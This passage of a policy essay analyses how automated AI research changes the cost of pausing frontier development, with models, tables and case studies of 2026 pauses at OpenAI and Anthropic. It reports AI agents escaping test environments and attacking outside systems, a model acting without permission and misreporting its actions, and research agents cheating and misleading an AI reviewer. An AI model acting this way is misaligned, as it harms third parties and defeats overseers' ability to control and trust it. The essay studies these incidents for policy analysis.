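A leader that has automated its research more than its rival can slow down without its lead shrinking. If the leader's research runs at triple speed and the rival's at normal speed, the leader can slow to a third of its pace and keep the same lead. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, it would need only a ninth of its research compute to do this. In general, if automation speeds up the leader's research by a factor of L and the rival's by a factor of R, the lead shrinks only if q, the fraction of its pace that the leader keeps, is below R ÷ L.

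IFP notes that, for society as a whole, deliberately "paced" automated research might still bring much faster improvements than today. If automation triples a developer's speed and the developer then cuts its pace in half, it still progresses one and a half times as fast as it did before automation.

If a rival depends heavily on copying, the leader can go even slower. In Gan's main scenario, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it uses about 0.9% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. The 0.9% figure assumes that the follower makes about four-fifths of its initial progress by copying, so a company with close domestic competitors shouldn't rely on it.

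### When the claim of a rising cost holds

Whether automation makes pausing more costly depends on what the leader counts as a cost and on whether its rival also automates. The table compares the same pauses before and after automation, assuming no copying and no growth in chips.

| Cost to the leader | Both developers go from normal to triple speed | Only the leader does, for six months before the halt |
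|---|---|---|
| Months of lead lost in a one-month halt | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |
| Log gap lost in a one-month halt | rises from 0.19 to 0.58 | stays at 0.19 |
| Share lost in a one-month halt | rises from 4 to 6 points | falls from 4 points to 1 |
| Share lost in a five-month halt | rises from 23 to 55 points | falls from 23 points to 6 |
| Progress forgone in a one-month halt, in months at the rival's pace | stays at 1 | rises from 1 to 3 |

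The argument about pausing assumes that the leader gains more from automation than its rivals do. In that case, the only cost in the table that rises is the progress the leader gives up, and a given pause is less likely to let a rival overtake it. Most of the other costs rise only if rivals automate too, which contradicts that assumption.

Copying weakens this contrast a little, because a rival gains more ground by copying a leader that is further ahead. But the most dangerous time for a developer worried about being overtaken is when everyone has automated research, leads are still only a few months long, and nobody knows exactly how long. A pause of a few weeks would probably be safe for a leader four months ahead, but if the lead were really only three weeks, the same pause could give a rival most of the two developers' combined capability.

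## Comparing the estimate with the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back parts of their work twice in the second half of 2026, while Google kept releasing new models. If the calculation is right, a developer with a four-month lead would stay ahead even after a complete halt of a few weeks, and all of these pauses were partial. Neither company visibly fell behind afterwards. But these cases can't show whether a pause sets a developer back further when research is automated, mainly because outsiders know so little about what each company would have done without pausing.

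### OpenAI in August

In mid-July, an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's announcement on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That halt had ended before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Even if that hold began right after the attack, it lasted only about six weeks.

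OpenAI continued other research during the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes smaller training runs and evaluations, which OpenAI used to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. But much of the work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had to wait until staff moved it to more secure systems.

For a time, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. This restriction could weaken the feedback loop directly, because it took some of AI's help away from research. If AI makes research L times as fast, a developer that does without it for m months falls behind its original course by

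m × (1 − 1 ÷ L) months.

With a speed-up of 1.7, the central estimate for Anthropic, a month without AI would set research back about 12 days. With a speed-up of 3 the loss would be 20 days, and with a speed-up of 10 it would be 27. Developers therefore lose more time to this kind of pause as automation increases, though never as much as they would to a complete halt. OpenAI probably lost less time than the formula implies, since it soon restored a limited way to run code and the restriction didn't cover jobs without such tools.

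OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI gave it a record ECI score of 167, four points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out in June. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have risen by about three points between the two releases, so the public trend shows no sign of a pause.

The score mostly reflects earlier work, so it doesn't show that the pause was harmless. OpenAI already suspected on 7 August that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it released Astra only six days after restarting the large run. These dates make it unlikely that the released version came from that run, although The Straits Times describes Astra as the model the run was meant to produce.

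OpenAI also chose to pause when its models were improving quickly. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman gives "extremely rapid" progress as a reason for stopping. A company that pauses when it has an unusually strong model will tend to score well soon afterwards, however much the pause set it back.

The new safeguards may eventually delay research more than the two-week halt did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. If it covered all research computing, the same chips would do 83% as much research work. Under Gan's square-root assumption, research would then run about 9% slower and lose two weeks of progress in five and a half months. Much research computing needs no such monitoring, so the real loss should be smaller, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

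### OpenAI in September

The next pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a model in training that was supposed to be offline found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

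This pause was broader than the one in August, but its length is unclear. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had fixed the problem. The company doesn't appear to have announced a restart date. Altman and Brockman later called the suspension a real competitive disadvantage, but nobody outside the company can express that disadvantage in months without knowing how long the suspension lasted.

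In a separate decision, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model sometimes acted without permission or gave a false account of what it had done. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the suspension of training did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI intends to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series.

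OpenAI therefore gave up a release but kept most of the work behind it. It may still have lost some research speed, because a model that misreports its own actions is less useful for research. If the suspension covered OpenAI's most capable models but not GPT-6.1 Astra, the company must have had a stronger model in training. Anyone who judged OpenAI's position in October by its released models would have missed at least two of its newest systems.

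### Anthropic in the summer

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests. It wrote in a post on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Reinforcement learning could continue in its other environments.

Evidence from inside the company is better for this pause than for any of the others. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The pause clearly didn't stop progress, but METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, is too imprecise to rule out a delay of several weeks.

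### Anthropic from November

Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

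His essay of 30 November also says smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

The staff moves could outlast the delay. If they reduce the capabilities staff by a tenth and labour accounts for a third of research effort, effort would fall by about 3.5%. That would set Anthropic back by up to a day each month until it replaced those people or AI took over their work.

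Outsiders can't check the original schedule. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that presenting the normal schedule as a pause would be so serious that someone would probably expose it.

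There is better evidence that a delay occurred. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. But the prospectus can't show how much of the delay would have happened without the new safety standard.

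Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the delay did not immediately weaken its public position. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse. A delay in pretraining should affect public models only in 2027, since a training run typically takes about three months and is followed by further training and tests.

### Rivals during the pauses

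Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding agents. The timing suggests that Google was not taking advantage of Anthropic's delay. If training Neon took three months, Google started by mid-August, before OpenAI's suspension in September and Anthropic's delay in November.

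Google might still benefit later by continuing to train while the other two companies hold back. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that Google was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. If so, Google already gets some of the same help from AI as Anthropic does, and is one of the rivals that don't need to copy the leader.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Kimi came within 0.6 points of Astra on another public ranking, the Respan Index. This suggests that Chinese developers were keeping up with released models in the autumn, though a single ranking is weak evidence of overall capability and Astra wasn't OpenAI's strongest model by then.

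Chinese laboratories may find it harder to follow US companies that keep new models private. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US ones. If the US companies held each new model back for another six months but kept improving their models internally, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The holds on GPT-6.1 Astra and on Anthropic's newer models could therefore help the leaders stay ahead of Chinese laboratories, but they don't protect the leaders against Google.

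### What six weeks is worth

At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of frontier progress is worth

15 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.7 points.

The table compares this with the gaps between developers, which it converts into points at the same pace where necessary.

| Gap | Size in ECI points | Part of the gap that six weeks would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of the ECI, seven weeks | 2.0 | 86% |
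| Three months between US companies | 3.8 | 46% |
| Best closed and best open-weight models | 8 | 22% |
| Nine months between US and Chinese models | 11.3 | 15% |

Amodei is therefore right to call six weeks substantial in a contest with other US companies, though six weeks matters much less against Chinese ones. These figures assume that Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks. If smaller-scale research made up for half of the delay, Anthropic would lose three weeks, or about 0.9 points.

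The model of capability share gives similar results. The next table assumes that effective compute would grow tenfold a year without AI's help, and that AI speeds up both developers' research by a factor of 1.7.

| Leader's share | No pause | Six weeks lost | Three weeks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months ahead | 79% | 70% | 75% |
| Seven weeks ahead | 63% | 52% | 57% |

The leader stays ahead in every case, but a leader with a seven-week lead would be only a week ahead after a complete halt. If Anthropic extended the delay into February, a rival seven weeks behind could pass it unless the smaller-scale research made up enough of the lost time.

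Anthropic may also have given up more progress than its rivals gained. If its models were improving by 30 points a year and everyone else's by 15, Anthropic would lose about 3.5 points of progress in a complete six-week halt, while its rivals would gain 1.7. The 30 is only an illustration, because Anthropic may have started from a slower pace than the frontier as a whole.

How much ground Anthropic loses by pausing also depends on whether its rivals pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much as they had slowed Anthropic. If both lost six weeks, the gap between them would hardly change, but both would lose ground to Google. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI alone would then show almost no loss from the pause.

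### Why the cases can't settle the argument

If the compounding argument holds, a pause after more automation should set a leader back more than a similar pause before it. The pauses of 2026 don't include such a pair. OpenAI mainly stopped reinforcement learning and tool use, while Anthropic delayed pretraining. The two companies acted within a few months of each other, and neither had made a comparable pause a year earlier. Amodei had written in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so Anthropic did not set out to test a complete stop.

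Even two similar pauses would be hard to compare using public scores. Suppose a developer pauses twice for six weeks, and its pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year between the pauses. It would lose about 1.7 points more progress in the second pause than in the first, but the uncertainty range for a single model's score can be several times as wide as that difference.

If analysts could measure the cost of each pause with a standard error of three points, they would need about 25 pauses before the change and 25 after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. The industry won't have that many pauses. With a standard error of half a point, one pause before the change and one after it would be enough to detect the difference, though not to identify its cause.

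Comparing the estimate with the pauses requires knowing how much progress each developer would have made without pausing. Public releases don't show this, because companies choose when to release models and often keep stronger ones in reserve. A company may also have been about to finish a training run or receive more chips when it paused.

### Data that would allow a test

Developers could start by recording their plans before they pause. An outside evaluator could keep a dated copy of the training schedule, including the number of chips for each run, and later compare it with what happened. This would answer the question about Anthropic's original November date without making the schedule public.

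The evaluator would also need scores for several developers' internal models at fixed intervals, such as every two weeks. It would have to run the same private tests on released and unreleased models, with enough tasks to keep the error near half a point. With scores from before, during and after a pause, it could tell whether the developer returned to its old pace. Rivals' scores would show whether the whole frontier had sped up or slowed down.

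OpenAI plans to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. These scores could show the effect of a delay in pretraining but probably not the effect of the August pause in reinforcement learning. UA.News reports that Pachocki also acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare across companies, since each calculates them differently. An evaluator could avoid that problem by testing every model on the same hidden text with the same method.

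To explain a change in pace, analysts would need to know which models researchers could use and how each developer divided its chips and staff among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and safety work. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of losing AI help from the effect of losing computing time in a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods could provide repeated small tests of the effect of losing AI help, if an evaluator recorded research progress before and during each one.

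With these records, analysts could compare the ground lost in similar pauses at different levels of research speed-up. They should measure the loss in months of a rival's progress as well as in points, because the loss in points would rise even if every developer had sped up equally.

Companies may resist giving outsiders this much information. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that AI companies have let in embedded evaluators without giving them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The evaluators could publish only the estimated loss from each pause and keep the schedules, methods and internal scores private. That would still reveal something about a company's pace, but much less than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment would.

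## Deciding whether a commitment should bind before research is automated

Developers have to decide what to promise, and when the promise should start to restrict them, before anyone can measure how automation changes what they would give up by pausing. The promise could require a developer to slow or stop parts of its work while people still do most AI research, or only once AI does most of it.

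A developer can make a commitment long before it binds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, supports if-then commitments, in which a company states in advance what it will do if its AI becomes dangerous in a specified way. He wants companies to publish rough versions early and keep revising them, because research on AI risks could take decades to mature. People who accept this can still disagree about when a commitment should start to restrict what the developer does.

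### Why a good plan can stop being good

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best option when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. A plan to pause becomes time-inconsistent when the developer receives part of the reward for promising to pause before the pause begins. A rising cost of pausing doesn't cause this by itself, because a developer that foresaw the rise would have allowed for it in the plan.

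Suppose a developer promises to pause for a month at a later date. A rival believes the promise and delays a risky training run. That delay is worth 5 units to the developer. The pause itself will bring the developer some safety benefit and shrink its lead. The figures are hypothetical, and the safety benefit includes only the developer's own share.

| | Pause before automation | Pause after automation | Pause after automation, with better safety research |
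|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the rival's belief | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety benefit | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Cost of the pause | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Value of the whole plan at the start | +4 | +3 | +6 |
| Value of pausing when the date comes | −1 | −2 | +1 |

With a pause after automation and ordinary safety research, the plan is worth 3 units, so promising to pause makes sense. But when the date comes, the developer already has the 5 units from the rival's restraint and would lose 2 by pausing, so it doesn't pause. A rival that can predict this won't put off its training run, and the developer gets nothing.

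With a 1.5-unit penalty for breaking its promise, such as a fine, the developer would keep the early promise and break the late one. This is the main argument for binding early. In the last column, though, the developer would pause even without a penalty. It gives up just as much by pausing, but it gains more from the month than it gives up.

The developer's goals also affect how much automation increases the temptation to break a promise. The increase is small if the developer only wants to stay ahead, but much larger if it hopes to build a decisive advantage.

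Time inconsistency can also make a pause too long, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Suppose people give full weight to dangers today and half weight to anything in the future. Restarting development carries a risk they rate at 10 and brings benefits a year later that they rate at 15. When they plan the restart in advance, they halve both values, so the benefits outweigh the risk, 7.5 to 5. On the day itself, they count the risk in full, so it outweighs the benefits, 10 to 7.5. They then put off the restart, and they can do the same every year.

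Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such procrastination, but that a single dominant developer or an international body might fall into it. A company with close rivals is more likely to resume too soon.

### What a late start could miss

Progress may be very fast by the time AI does most of the research. In Gan's 18-month scenario, half of the progress towards AI that outperforms top experts comes in the last three months. If an 11-week assessment, as long as METR's at Anthropic, began at the start of those three months, AI would be nearly 90% of the way to that level by the time the assessment ended.

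Three-quarters of the danger in the scenario also falls in those last three months. Gan assumed this, so the scenario isn't evidence of how likely it is. But it does show that a developer could pass the point where it had promised to stop while evaluators were still working out whether it had got there.

Outsiders can also check research more easily when people do it. If hundreds of researchers are building a model, an evaluator can interview them separately and compare their accounts, and any of them can report a broken promise. When agents do the work, there are fewer witnesses and far more text to read. Other AI systems can help search the agents' records, but then the evaluator has to trust those systems. IFP warns that automation could reduce human oversight while models improve faster than companies' monitoring does.

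Serious harm may also come before full automation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A commitment that takes effect only once AI does most of the research might not bind by then.

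### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't define precisely) is technically ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom's main reason is that he expects a "safety windfall". Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which of their methods will still work. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress on safety for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems. A month of waiting would therefore be most useful just after the system is ready.

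His simplest model compares two ways of dying. People who wait may die of ordinary causes, and people who launch early may die in a catastrophe. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, which gives yearly death rates of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the probability of catastrophe is p₀ today and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that gives people the longest expected life is

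t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if the result is negative. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 20%.

| Reduction in risk each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if safety research is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is fast. When Bostrom adds the windfall, the best pause after AGI is ready often lasts months or a few years.

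Even that is longer than the leading companies' lead of a few months. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to pause, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that current leads allow little time for one. His argument would be stronger if automation gave one developer a much larger lead, as it does in the calculation where only the leader automates.

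The paper drew sharp criticism for counting only people alive today. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote the calculation without mentioning the moral and practical problems it assumes away. Bostrom replied that he endorses this way of counting only as one possible part of ethics, not the whole of it. His paper cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count too.

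The dispute over which people count affects how long to pause more than when to start, because researchers would learn just as much from the finished system either way. The starting date depends more on the assumption that the danger comes mainly from launching the system. Bostrom does consider a version in which ordinary death rates double once AGI is ready, and the best pause gets only modestly shorter. But the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. If a powerful system can do serious harm while researchers study it, a developer can't count on collecting the safety windfall without causing such harm.

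Bostrom also fears that a premature pause would use up people's willingness to pause again. They might see no benefit from it and refuse the next one. If warnings went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, people would also take later warnings less seriously. The events of 2026 give this worry little support, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work in the summer and again in the autumn. But most of these pauses followed incidents that made the reason for pausing obvious.

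### Safety research done by AI

The case for waiting is stronger if AI can do much of the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, stating falsehoods under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic.

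For each fault, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small open-weight model. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw how it scored on several tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A method's score combined the share of possible improvement it achieved on each test, and a method had to improve the results on every test to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

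The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They did no better when they started from a human idea.

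Running the AI model behind an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents could work for 48 hours for about $960. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. But the comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Another experiment was closer to what a developer might do in a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

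These results cover only faults that a test can measure. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, although a model trying harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

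Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability as faults get harder to observe. In a month, one chip can complete about 1,400 half-hour training runs, but it can test only ten times for a fault that takes three days of an agent's work to appear. Capabilities researchers often get faster feedback, so automation may speed up their work more than safety work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers can't be reliably tested, so AI could produce convincing answers with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer might then end its pause falsely believing that its next model was safe. Stronger models could make this worse by producing more persuasive work, even without intending to deceive anyone.

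The evidence for productive AI safety research is strongest for work that current models can already do, which weakens the case for waiting for stronger models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the delay in its pretraining to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but the company evidently had plenty of useful work to do.

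### Comparing a month's cost with its safety work

Gan calculates the safety value of a month's pause as

v = m × A − w.

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the present model. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's scenario starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe, so A is ln 4, or about 1.39. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later danger, so m is about 0.086, while w is about 0.002. A month's pause at the start therefore reduces hazard by about 0.117 units. The benefit of pausing for a month falls as development continues and becomes negative after almost 16 months, when the present model is dangerous and much of the danger has already passed.

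This conflicts with Bostrom's advice, so Gan also considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario. The next table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its chips from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Catastrophe risk with the best start | Catastrophe risk with a start at month 0 |
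|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | half | 9.2 | 27% | 30% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research improves and early findings become outdated, both together. Even then, starting too early raises the risk by only three percentage points. Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions largely because Gan counts danger that builds up throughout development, while Bostrom places most of it at launch.

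Gan's month 0 comes after AI has automated software engineering, so the table doesn't evaluate a pause today. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The comparison is better for identifying what the answer depends on than for choosing a month.

How a developer uses a pause may matter more than when it pauses. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255 units if the developer moves its capability-research chips to safety research, but only about 0.06 if it devotes all its chips to serving customers. IFP's proposal for pacing would allow either use. The developer would fall equally far behind a rival that kept working in both cases, but it would gain much less safety if it spent the pause selling more of its existing AI.

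Gan's model also assumes that the developer carries out its plan. In reality, it may break a late promise or notice too late that the promise should have started to bind. Let p be the probability that the late pause happens, R the value of a later month's safety work relative to an earlier month's, and k the relative cost. If the developer can afford to lose a fixed amount of its lead, it should wait only if

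p × R > k.

| Later month's safety work (R) | Later month's cost (k) | Required probability that the late pause happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | more than 50% |
| 3 times | unchanged | more than 33% |
| 3 times | 2 times | more than 67% |
| 3 times | 3 times | waiting is never better |

If the developer has a 70% chance of noticing the trigger in time and a 60% chance of then keeping its commitment, the chance that it does both, p, is 42%. Safety research would then have to become about 2.4 times as valuable to justify waiting, even if the cost of a pause didn't rise. If that cost doubled, safety research would have to become about 4.8 times as valuable. A rising cost is therefore a reason not to wait, but deciding when the commitment should bind also requires estimates of R and p.

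### Whether "before" is still available

It is too late to promise a pause before AI contributes to AI research, because AI already does. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. At the end of 2026, a developer could probably still promise to pause before AI does most of its research, but perhaps not for much longer. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and that METR, in a simple forecast, projects that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032.

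Because automation is gradual, a commitment can start to bind at several points in between.

| When the commitment binds | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Now, with a light restriction | The developer shows that it can keep a promise while doing so is cheap | A short delay leaves little time for safety work |
| When AI leads about half of the research | People still understand much of the work, and AI can help with safety | Estimates of AI's share are rough and come from the developer |
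| When AI does all the software engineering | Most of the danger in Gan's scenario is still ahead | The developer may already feel strong pressure to continue |
| When AI can build its successor alone | AI can give the most help with safety research | Few people may understand the research well enough to judge it |
| When AGI is ready but not yet in wide use | Researchers can study the actual system | It may already have caused harm in testing |

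A developer could accept a light restriction now and a stricter one at each later stage, instead of choosing only one of these dates. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period works somewhat like this, because it restricts research more as development cycles get shorter. Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days and left open whether Anthropic will lengthen its own period.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a much stricter rule, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban already in force avoids the risk that a trigger comes too late. But it would also rule out the policy Bostrom considers best, letting test results determine how long to wait.

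It seems better to start with light restrictions now and take the longest pause around the time AI can do all the software engineering but people still direct the research. Current models are already useful for safety work, and p is likely to fall as progress speeds up. The case for waiting longer would be stronger if developers showed that AI could also do alignment research that no simple test can check.

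Gradual automation also makes it easy to keep postponing a pause. If each new model is better at safety research than the last, a developer can always find a reason to wait for the next one. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise has no date, and Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met, at a time when it might have the most to lose by stopping.

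## Writing the trigger for a pause

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to doubt that it could build AI safely would be hard to enforce, because nobody could show that the company had broken it. A usable commitment needs a trigger, meaning a measured condition at which it starts to bind. It should specify:

- what the developer measures
- the level at which the commitment binds
- who judges whether the developer has reached that level
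- which work stops
- what ends the pause

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run covers only part of this list. The company named the work that would stop, but according to The Straits Times, it will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic judges that progress itself, so a rival can't predict from this case when the company would pause again.

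The binding level also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a commitment binds when the pace doubles. It would narrowly fail to bind under the central estimate. It also wouldn't bind if the evaluator had to be confident that the pace had doubled, because the true figure could be 1.5. But a commitment that binds unless the evaluator is confident that the pace hasn't doubled would take effect, because the true figure could be 2.8.

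The end of a pause is just as easy to leave vague. A developer that only has to wait for a set date could resume without having fixed anything. Under a condition such as "until the model is safe", it could resume whenever its managers liked, or never. It would be better to set a test that the developer can pass by doing safety work. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants the first industry-wide threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. An evaluator could test this by planting known misbehaviour in the records of AI agents and counting how much of it the developer's monitors catch.

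### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary framework that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and all three frameworks cover the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in its third major version since February 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways for the company to reach its research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of AI progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

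Anthropic clarified in April that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, which staff already estimated had far more than doubled. The baseline has also changed since February, when it was the progress from 2018 to 2024. The later text that Zinner describes uses both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. There may be good reasons for the change, but being able to revise the baseline lets a developer move its threshold.

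On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Others had used past data to reach a view similar to the one in the filing. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

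Counting expected progress lets the threshold take effect before benchmark scores confirm a new trend, but outsiders can't check a forecast that the company keeps private. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner also found no announcement outside the filing although, according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had promised five days earlier to publish a report on where the company stood against its policy.

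The threshold came into force well after automation had begun, and meeting it doesn't require Anthropic to pause. The company plans to supervise its critical development work more closely by recording it and using AI to search the records for threats from people and AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

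OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, AI self-improvement reaches High when a model helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical when OpenAI either has a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or sustains, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

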